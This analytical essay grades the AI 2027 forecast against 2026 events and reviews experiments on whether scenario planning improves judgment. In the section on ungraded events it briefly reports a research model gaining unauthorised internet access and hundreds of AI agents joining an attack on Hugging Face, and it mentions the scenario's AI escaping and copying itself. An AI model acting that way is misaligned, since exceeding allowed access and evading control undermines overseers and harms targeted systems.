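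In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the figure to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) followed on 16 August with the full regrading and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Kokotajlo used 75%, which puts full automation of coding in mid-2027. The rise from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the forecasters had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which had been a clear miss.

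The forecasters graded the scenario together but still gave different dates for automated coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### Speed errors and structural errors

Rescaling a scenario's timeline corrects errors of speed, where events happen for the same reasons as in the scenario but sooner or later, but not errors of structure, where the scenario has the wrong causes or omits one. If speed were the only error, one multiplier would fit every prediction. For example, at 0.65 times the predicted pace, revenue, benchmark scores and politics 20 months after publication would all look like the scenario at 13 months.

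A missing variable usually affects some quantities more than others, so a scenario that omits it should have larger errors in some categories than in others, or fail to account for major events. Uneven errors can help a critic decide where to look, but the critic still has to find the cause, because a bad measure or a wrong starting figure can also produce them.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened | Would a slower pace explain it? |
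|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Yes |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | No, it was ahead |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Yes |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rises from an estimate for early 2025 | Reached roughly that estimate in late 2025 | Only partly |
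| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | No, a slower pace would widen it |
| China begins merging its AI companies | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 | For a few months |

The valuation error mostly disappeared on its own. By spring 2026, Lifland judged that the leading companies were close to the $1 trillion valuation that the scenario gives for April. An error that disappears within months probably wasn't caused by an omitted variable.

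Research speed-up scored only 17% in February, but Kokotajlo explained that most of the shortfall came from an error in the starting level. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. If a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over nine months, and the true figure rises from 1.05 to 1.25, both rise by 0.2. But the prediction scores only 25%, because 1.25 is a quarter of the way from 1.2 to 1.4.

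The gap between American companies is a better candidate for a structural error. Slowing the whole story to 65% of its pace would stretch a lead of 3–9 months to about 5–14 months, and the real gap was 0–2 months. The 65% figure measures the pace of progress, so it doesn't cover the lead. One reader of the grading doubted that any company was in the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas, and asked which one the forecasters meant. *AI 2027* included the lead but gave it the wrong value, so the error is not an omission. However, critics such as Harms had disputed that value, and the slowdown ending depends on it.

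The story's predictions about China are harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues counted its mid-2026 episode, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because they had seen no sign that the government was consolidating its AI companies. The story's estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI compute still seemed reasonable to them, and China's best models were four to seven months behind the American ones, close to the story's six. These figures are weak evidence for the story's political predictions, though, because they describe China before nationalisation has had any effect.

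A slower pace than predicted could explain the miss for a while. The scenario places nationalisation in mid-2026, about 14 months after publication. At 0.75 times the scenario's pace, it would come about 19 months after publication, in November 2026. If Chinese companies are still competing with one another in mid-2027, pace will no longer be a good explanation.

### The November reversal

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. That put reality five months ahead of the story on research acceleration, which had scored badly in February. The story's multiplier is higher at this point, but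 it covers only better algorithms, which are about half of progress.

Less than three months earlier, the project's model had put the chance of this much acceleration at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028.

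Nineteen months after publication, this measure had reached the level the story gave for its 24th month, a pace of about 125%. Applying August's 75% to the whole calendar would have hidden this faster pace.

Another measure pointed the opposite way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looked at the length of tasks, in human working time, that AIs complete 80% of the time. The lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times those measured on real work inside OpenAI and 114 times those at Google, and the gap with OpenAI's figures grew between June and October. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scenario's forecast was for METR's benchmark tasks, which are tidier than daily work. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in February that the trend on METR's own tests was roughly on schedule.

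If both findings are right, *AI 2027* has a structural error. In the scenario, research speeds up because AIs take on longer and longer jobs. But Anthropic may have sped up while AIs were still reliable only on fairly short real jobs, in which case something else caused part of the speedup.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that growth in compute for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, an analyst who overlooks the extra compute will credit the AIs with too much of the acceleration. This is omitted-variable bias in the ordinary statistical sense, and it would affect the estimate that led the forecasters to shorten their timelines.

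### What happened in 2026 that the forecasters did not grade

The authors graded what they had predicted, so anything they left out is more likely to turn up in the news.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

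*AI 2027* includes a pause, but only in October 2027, in the slowdown ending. In reality, two companies stopped without a committee vote, even though their rivals were close behind, but they stopped only briefly. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Companies' willingness to pause would become decisive only if they were prepared to stop for much longer.

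Since August, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable condition to hold fixed, and the forecasters state it openly, but it means that a deliberate pause can no longer count as an error in their dates.

**Data centres.** On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, but the protest doesn't affect construction, and by then OpenBrain's data centres draw 6 gigawatts. The scenario's 2026 episodes therefore leave out local consent to building. That consent would be decisive if refusals left the leading companies short of compute, but would matter much less if developers can move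 to the next county.

These votes also complicate what Lifland and colleagues called their biggest predictive error, the public salience of AI. They had expected a survey measure of it to rise, and it hadn't, but people can vote against a data centre without telling a pollster that AI is a major problem. Replying to readers, one of the forecasters wrote that they perhaps should have left this category out of the pace score, because public awareness doesn't change how fast AI advances. Leaving it out is sensible for estimating when a technology could arrive, but it would be a mistake when looking for omitted variables, since public attention can lead societies to regulate companies or refuse them land.

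The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The Pentagon then named the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries (Platformer, *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*). OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier. In August a federal judge in California voided the designation as unlawful retaliation (Mint Research, 2026). But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*,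 November 2026).

In *AI 2027*, the military buys more from the leading company in late 2026, slowed only by bureaucracy. The scenario's 2026 episodes don't include a dispute between the government and a leading company over how the military may use AI. This omission matters because the slowdown ending depends on the trailing companies not suing when the government takes over their compute. Anthropic sued over a smaller demand, which is evidence against that assumption, though OpenAI's quick deal suggests that some companies would cooperate.

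**AI break-ins.** In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that an escaped AI might be able to hack into servers and copy itself. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's investigation that August. The scenario included the danger, but placed it later and only as a test result. It also rates OpenBrain's mid-2026 security on a scale based on human attackers, such as criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues were unsure where AI agents belong on that scale, and noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is secure against them yet.

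### Scores from other people

An AI consultant unconnected with the AI Futures Project tracks 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. A 2026 tally listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Of the 31 with a clear verdict, 27 were at least on track. The other 22 predictions were undecided.

The consultant noticed that dangers were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. Most capability predictions were late, yet by spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, an ability the tracker had dated to early 2027 with the fictional Agent-2. If the pattern is real, the scenario ties hacking too closely to general ability, and a single multiplier would hide the mistake by averaging late capabilities with early risks. The evidence is limited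 because one person decides each prediction's status with help from AI agents and calibrates partly against the AI Futures Project's grading.

At least two people also scored Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* two years after it was published, both relying heavily on AI to gather evidence. The first, in March 2026, considered revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure at the time was about $60 billion. This looks like an error about speed, since revenue was growing quickly in the predicted direction.

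The second, in mid-2026, rated three of eight predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge and one wrong. Models were improving about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, and spending on data centres had exceeded the essay's projections. The wrong prediction was that open-weight models would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. Instead, Chinese open models were roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper to use.

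Changing the forecast's pace would not fix that, because the trend went the other way. The reversed trend also affects Aschenbrenner's advice that the government guard model weights and algorithms as national secrets, so that America could turn its lead into a lasting advantage. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy delays access to the technology but does little to prevent it. Some Chinese developers have allegedly trained models on the outputs of American ones. If so, the case for guarding weights is weaker still, because this kind of copying doesn't require stealing them.

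One commenter disputed the verdict, arguing that open models are still well behind and that investors' enthusiasm for closed ones shows that the advantage is real. Aschenbrenner could also have meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which they have. The person who scored the essay used the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. *AI 2027*, written ten months later, did not repeat the mistake. In its scenario, an open model matches OpenBrain's late-2025 public model by early 2026.

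Graders also need to know whether other forecasters made the same errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most expected human-level AI within 15 years and thought it could be catastrophic, so their views were fairly close to those behind *AI 2027*.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
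| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The *AI 2027* team predicted revenue much more accurately than this group, but also overestimated public concern. Forecasters who expect AI to be enormously important may also expect everyone else to notice sooner.

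Most forecasters have erred in the other direction on AI progress itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) had all expected too little progress. Those who expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

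### Can the authors mark their own work?

People who grade their own forecasts have many chances to favor themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo decided which predictions to count, how to group them and which version of a prediction to use. By METR's measure, the length of coding task that AIs can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

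Other predictions were too vague to grade without a judgment call. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, unless users provoked them. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, users had encouraged it, but it also acted partly on its own. The authors left open whether this counted against the prediction.

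They were strict in other places. They measured research speed-up from their original starting estimate, which produced the embarrassing 17%, and they publish a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction so that sceptics can reweight the scores. The bigger problem is that a grader starts from the scenario's own predictions, so a fair grading of revenue, benchmarks and compute can still leave out something the scenario omitted, such as a ballot measure.

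### What early grades say about takeoff

A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories. Until early 2027 life goes on fairly normally, and then AI leaps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most office work. Getting the first story right doesn't make the second one true. The AI Futures Project partly agrees, since it relied heavily on extending trends in a straight line through 2026 and made them steeper after that.

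How much a correct prediction should change someone's mind depends on whether people who hold the rival view also predicted it. Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance. If believers and sceptics both gave the progress of 2025 an 80% chance, seeing it should leave the reader at 30%. But if believers gave some later event a 15% chance and sceptics gave it 3%, seeing it should raise the reader's estimate to about 68% (0.045 ÷ 0.066). An event that surprised both sides can therefore be better evidence than one that both expected.

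METR's November finding might be an event of this kind, because it concerns the process supposed to cause takeoff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The explosion depends on whether better AIs produce enough research to make still better AIs at an increasing rate, even without extra compute.

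Tadepalli accepts that the finding bears on automated AI research, but not that it bears on the next step, from there to superintelligence. Many people who expect slow progress think that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it takes time. On that view, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, as the forecasters now expect, and still not lead quickly to superintelligence. Settling this disagreement would require data from fields where somebody first has to run a trial or build a machine, and *AI 2027* makes few predictions about those fields for the period before takeoff.

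## Whether several scenarios improve judgment

Grading shows where a scenario went wrong only after its dates have passed, but scenario planners promise help before then. They expect people who have worked through several contrasting futures to judge what is coming better than people who have read one story or none. Experiments, mostly on students, have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers measured different kinds of improvement.

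### What could improve

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 phones next month and is 90% sure that sales will be between 95 and 105. After reading an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, the manager raises the forecast to 110 and widens the range to 80–140. The shop sells 98 phones. The manager's new range is wider, but the new forecast is less accurate because it misses by 12 phones instead of 2.

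Whether the wider range is an improvement depends on calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true figure about nine times in ten. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so widening them usually helps, but a range of 0 to 10,000 would always contain the true figure but be useless for ordering stock. The manager could also become more confident in the forecasts and more satisfied with the order even as the forecasts got worse.

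### Ranges and confidence

The best-known evidence for scenarios comes from four experiments that the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker published in 1993. Two of them dealt with confidence ranges. MBA students forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios.

According to Schoemaker, scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Overconfidence makes people's estimated ranges too narrow, while the conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story of an extreme outcome seem too likely, which widens the range. But the two errors may not be the same size, and a vivid enough story could make the range too wide.

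The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek used a control group in 1996 and found the opposite effect. Their psychology students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because of the control group or because the MBA students knew more about their topics.

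### Explaining a second outcome

People who explain how an event could happen come to think it more likely, even when they know the event is imaginary. Psychologists call this the explanation bias, and a persuasive takeoff narrative could have the same effect on its readers. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether explaining another outcome removes the bias.

In their most realistic experiment, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in one division, early in the 1993 season. Some then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down possible explanations. Others did this and then explained a win by another team. Everyone estimated the Expos' chance of winning.

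| What participants explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a win by a plausible rival removed most or all of the bias, but explaining a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost everybody expected to finish last, barely reduced it. People who had explained a plausible rival's win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, though most of them had written nothing about that team. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Considering one good alternative seems to have made people think of others.

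In another experiment, with 548 students and an imaginary football match, a second explanation helped even when it didn't contradict the first. Students who explained both a narrow win and a crushing win by the same team gave judgments as balanced as those of students who explained a win for each side. Their memories were still slanted towards facts that favoured the team they had written about, so the second explanation can't have worked by reminding them of neglected evidence. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a second outcome led students to imagine more possible outcomes.

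However, Hirt and Markman counted a judgment as unbiased if it matched that of people who had explained nothing, and those people could be wrong too. In a third experiment, 307 students read about two fire fighters, one successful and one not, whose test answers showed no link between taking risks and success. The evidence they read supported a correlation of zero, but students who explained nothing estimated 0.32. Explaining why risk-takers might do well raised the estimate to 0.65, and explaining why they might do badly lowered it to −0.17. Explaining two different relationships brought it back to between 0.26 and 0.33.

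The baseball fans' starting point was doubtful too. Fans who explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos on average, yet gave the Expos a 46% chance. If they gave the Phillies as much, only 8% was left for the other five teams. Hirt and Markman didn't score the forecasts, but because the Expos lost, we can calculate Brier scores for the average estimates, where lower is better. Fans who explained only an Expos win would score 0.47, those who explained nothing 0.21, and those who also explained a Cardinals win 0.20. The second explanation therefore undid the damage from the first, but left the forecasts barely better than those of fans who explained nothing. One season is also far too little to show who forecasts well.

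### Decisions and the people who make them

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found in an experiment with 252 graduate management students that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are described as gains instead of losses. It also improved decision quality more than the usual strategic planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the second result is closer to a finding about satisfaction.

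Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops with experts for American transport agencies that were choosing investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited shippers, hauliers, officials and consultants for their knowledge of the region. In the first two workshops, each expert judged every investment before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after an afternoon in which the groups compared all the scenarios. Each time, they recommended for or against the investment and stated their level of confidence.

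After seeing several scenarios, experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 judgments (69%), but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because increases and decreases cancelled out. This is the result least favourable to the idea that scenarios reduce overconfidence, though it can't show whether the experts became better calibrated, because nobody knows which investments will prove worthwhile.

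Experts who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their opinions in its direction. Among changed judgments about investments that a group had voted useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. For investments voted wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Some agreement between votes and shifts is unsurprising, because the same experts cast the votes and then changed their judgments. At the port, experts who had been certain beforehand changed only about 37% of their judgments, compared with an average of 71%.

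The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose between four options, ranging from building specific projects to setting aside money for later. They chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of discussion with other experts might have had a similar effect without scenarios.

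### Two stories about a phone

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). In the study, 68 business students saw graphs of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, said how sure they were of being within 5%, and decided how many units to make. A third saw only the graphs. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded either mildly or strongly.

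Goodwin and colleagues generated the graphs with a formula that set demand at 125 units plus or minus random noise, so the best forecast was always 125. On average, students missed it by 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild scenarios and 23.4 with strong ones. A standard forecasting program missed it by 10.7.

People tend to mistake the latest figure in a series for the start of a trend, and the scenarios made this worse. When the last week's demand was 10 units below a product's average, students without scenarios typically lowered their forecasts by about 11 units, and students with scenarios by about 15. For example, one phone had sold 134, 123 and then 99 units in its last three weeks. Its optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews, and its pessimistic one mentioned a dispute with a supplier. The fall in sales was noise, but it fitted the pessimistic scenario. Students seem to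 have believed whichever scenario matched the latest figure and ignored the other.

Calibration didn't improve either. Goodwin and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of demand that each student's confidence implied. It was typically 5 or 6 units, with or without scenarios, although the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others. Production plans were worse with scenarios. Out of a possible 696 units, students without scenarios would have sold 665 on average, and those with scenarios 628 or 643. Yet the students who had scenarios rated their usefulness for making forecasts above 4 out of 5.

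One objection to the scoring is that the scenarios described changes that might be coming, so a student who believed in the supplier dispute had a reason to forecast less than 125. The right answer didn't depend on the stories because a formula had produced the data. In a real company, the story about the supplier might have been the most valuable information available. The experiment therefore shows that people combine stories with data badly, but doesn't show that stories contain no useful information.

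Its findings about confidence fit earlier work that Goodwin and colleagues review. In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios, which made them more confident but no more accurate.

### Probabilities that add up to too much

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing scenario exercises in which people worked through possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's possible secession, and for Japan. As participants split broad futures into more specific ones, they gave each a higher probability, until the probabilities of rival futures totaled more than one, as support theory predicts.

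The exercise had the most effect on "foxes", Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas and are willing to change their minds. In his other tests, foxes forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. The hedgehogs had more to gain from opening their minds, but they largely resisted.

If the probabilities a reader gives to rival futures add up to more than 100%, a set that adds up to 100% would score better whichever future occurs. Suppose a reader gives three rival futures, one of which must occur, probabilities of 50%, 40% and 40%, a total of 130%. Taking 10 points off each leaves 40%, 30% and 30%. The Brier scores for the three futures, added together, change as follows.

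| Future that occurs | Score for 50%, 40%, 40% | Score for 40%, 30%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| The second or third | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The corrected forecasts are better in every case, but if one story was more vivid than the others, its share will still be too large after the total comes down to 100%. The correction also works only if the list leaves room for futures nobody has named.

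### Little evidence from real events

Most of these studies have a yardstick other than what later happened in the world.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Width of ranges | The same students' earlier ranges |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Confidence | Students without scenarios |
| Hirt and Markman | Judged likelihood | People who explained nothing |
| Meissner and Wulf | Framing bias and decision quality | Students using other planning tools |
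| Phadnis and colleagues | Recommendations, confidence and flexibility | The same experts' earlier answers |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Accuracy, confidence and production plans | Artificial data with a known average |

Only Goodwin and colleagues scored accuracy against a known answer, which they had written themselves. Tetlock asked about real countries, but the fault he found was that the probabilities did not add up correctly. The Polyscene hindcasts used real events, but they tested a program's scenarios rather than readers' judgment.

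Evidence from companies has a different weakness. Phadnis and colleagues mention a 2001 study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may be better able to afford planners. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, add that anecdotes about a method's successes are not enough to show that it works in general. That caution applies to Shell's famous 1973 scenarios.

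Chermack and colleagues are more positive in their 2026 overview, which introduces four articles in the *California Management Review*. They credit scenario planning with "proven advantages" for strategy, learning and decision-making. Schoemaker and Phadnis are among the co-authors, and the overview cites Phadnis's workshops as evidence that scenarios lead to more flexible strategies. But Chermack and colleagues note that the quality of scenarios varies widely and that there are no standard, objective criteria for judging it. They leave better measurement of how scenarios affect thinking to future research.

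None of the four articles reports an experiment on forecasts. One examines the public reports of 24 large Australian companies and finds that many treat climate scenarios as a formality. Another, by a long-serving NASA insider and a management scholar, describes how leaders at the Johnson Space Center rejected a set of scenarios in 2006 because they thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. The centre later adopted many of the ideas in them, including partnerships with private companies. This is a good example of scenarios slowly changing minds in a direction that events supported, but it is only one case. Private rockets were also flying by then, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the scenarios.

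### Why the results conflict

Considering a second, opposing future improved the judgment of Hirt and Markman's participants but harmed that of Goodwin's students, so the number of scenarios can't be the whole explanation. The number does seem to affect which shortcut people take. With two opposite stories, they can choose the one that matches the latest news, and with three, they can settle on the middle one, as Shell's managers did.

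Who wrote the stories may matter more. Hirt and Markman's participants wrote their own explanations, while Goodwin's students read a few paragraphs written by someone else. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who generated their own scenarios found them more plausible and became less overconfident. Someone who struggles to explain an outcome learns something about how likely it is, as the fans who had to explain a Marlins win presumably did.

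The form of the question also matters. Hirt and Markman's football scale ran from certain victory for one team to certain victory for the other, so moving towards one meant moving away from the other. Their baseball fans ranked seven teams, so raising the Phillies meant lowering another team. Tetlock's participants could raise the probability of every future at once. Scenarios may bring the same extra reasons to mind with both kinds of question, and those reasons produce a more balanced judgment only when rating one future as more likely means rating another as less likely.

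Even with a fixed pair of scenarios, seeing both can make people less sure which future is coming while exaggerating their view of what each would be like. In another paper, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a particular best-case or worst-case scenario was true. Having also seen the opposite scenario should not change the forecast, but people who had seen both gave more extreme forecasts, higher for the good future and lower for the bad one.

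### Reading one response to *AI 2027*

Someone who reads *AI 2027* and then a response scenario is like the fans who explained an Expos win and then a rival's. If the comparison holds, a plausible response can make the first story less convincing even if the response itself is unlikely. It may also prompt the reader to think of futures that neither scenario describes. A response that depends on something readers consider absurd would, like the Marlins win, leave the original story about as convincing as before. People writing responses should therefore probably choose a change that readers will accept, even if it is less dramatic.

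But the comparison is imperfect because readers don't explain anything themselves. Asking them to write a page on how *AI 2027* could fail to come true, before showing them anyone else's version, would be a closer equivalent and would work much like a premortem. Judging by the port experts who were certain of their views, readers with firm opinions may hardly change their minds.

Undoing a story's effect can also make a reader's estimate less accurate. Suppose a reader puts the chance of humans losing control of AI at 20%, raises it to 35% after reading *AI 2027*, and returns to 20% after reading a response. The response has helped if the best estimate from the evidence is 10%, but it has undone a useful correction if the best estimate is 40%. *AI 2027* contains arguments as well as vivid detail, and a reader who learned from the arguments should not return all the way to the original estimate.

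News would complicate matters as the last week's sales did. In November 2026, a reader who had just heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would probably have favoured the fast scenario, while one who had just heard that towns were voting against data centres would probably have favoured the slow one. Both events matter, but each is one observation, and having a matching scenario to hand could lead the reader to give that observation too much weight.

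The workshops offer a more hopeful comparison for policymakers. Considering several scenarios could move a government from a measure that suits one future, such as a licensing law designed for a single dominant company, to one it could adapt, such as the power to inspect whichever companies turn out to matter. But the transport experts became more flexible after comparing three or four scenarios, and reading one response gives policymakers less to compare. Flexibility is also a disadvantage if the fast story is right and the government should already have acted.

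Researchers could test this by randomly assigning several hundred people to read nothing, *AI 2027* alone, or *AI 2027* with one or more responses, and then asking everyone for probabilities on 50 questions that will resolve within a year. The probabilities for each question would have to add up to 100%. Brier scores a year later would show whether the responses made people more accurate or only less sure.

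### Conditional forecasts

Some forecasters already connect long-range scenarios to questions that can be scored. Sarma and colleagues argue that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecasts would differ under particular policies or investments, and using scenario planning to find the conditions worth asking about. They also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show which forecasters are well calibrated.

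The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a technique called conditional trees. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and asks an expert which nearer events would most change how likely they think it is. Each event becomes a question with a date. Forecasters then estimate how likely the event is, and how likely the distant outcome would be with and without it.

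Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by some date, and puts the chance of losing control at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of losing control must then be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%. If the forecaster had said 25%, at least one of the estimates would have to change. A probability tree exposes contradictions like this, which a story can hide.

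The tree also shows how much learning the answer to a question would improve the forecast. On the forecaster's own numbers, the expected Brier score for losing control is 0.09 without the answer (0.1 × 0.9). If the forecaster knew the answer, the expected score would be 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.08, an improvement of 0.01. If a different event had an even chance and moved the estimate only to 11% or 9%, the improvement would be 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. If a variable is decisive, learning its value should move the forecast a long way in such a calculation.

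In a 2024 study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how informative the questions were about extinction from AI by 2100. By the institute's measure, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is good evidence that interviews lead to better questions, although the measure relies on what a few forecasters believed would change their minds. Their forecasts for 2030 can be checked against events, but their views on how those events bear on extinction by 2100 can't.

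Another reason conditional forecasts are slow to score is that their conditions may never be met. A forecast of what will happen if governments freeze large training runs can be scored only if they do, and a forecast that depends on a rare event may go unscored for decades.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy specialists and superforecasters. For one question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimate what share of the panel will then say that each fits best. In the rapid scenario, AI can outdo any human software engineer, compress years of research into days or weeks, and develop new cancer treatments on its own. In the first results, published in November 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, 28%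 slow and about half moderate.

These shares must add up to 100%, so the panel can't inflate every future at once as Tetlock's participants did. But the panel's own members will decide which description fits, so they are partly forecasting expert opinion. The figures also predate the advances of 2026. If the panel repeats the question, the change in its answers will show how far those advances moved expert opinion, but the panel's accuracy will remain unknown until 2030.

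## Whether response scenarios do more than persuade

People who answer *AI 2027* with a story of their own usually hope that readers will end up with better beliefs. A sceptic can argue that readers will only end up with different ones:

- Imagining an event makes it seem likelier.
- This happens whether or not the event is likely.
- So a response scenario moves beliefs without making them more accurate.

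The conclusion also requires an unstated premise, that a response scenario only gives readers something to imagine. Experiments support the two stated premises fairly well, so the argument depends mostly on the unstated one.

### Experiments on imagining

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. An experiment on a university football team's coming season gave a similar result.

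Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people who had imagined being arrested or winning a contest thought that event more likely to happen to them. They also went door to door in Arizona, where a cable television company was about to start selling its service. They told some residents about the benefits of cable and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Both groups received the same facts about the service, though some people in the second may have learned from the exercise that they would like cable.

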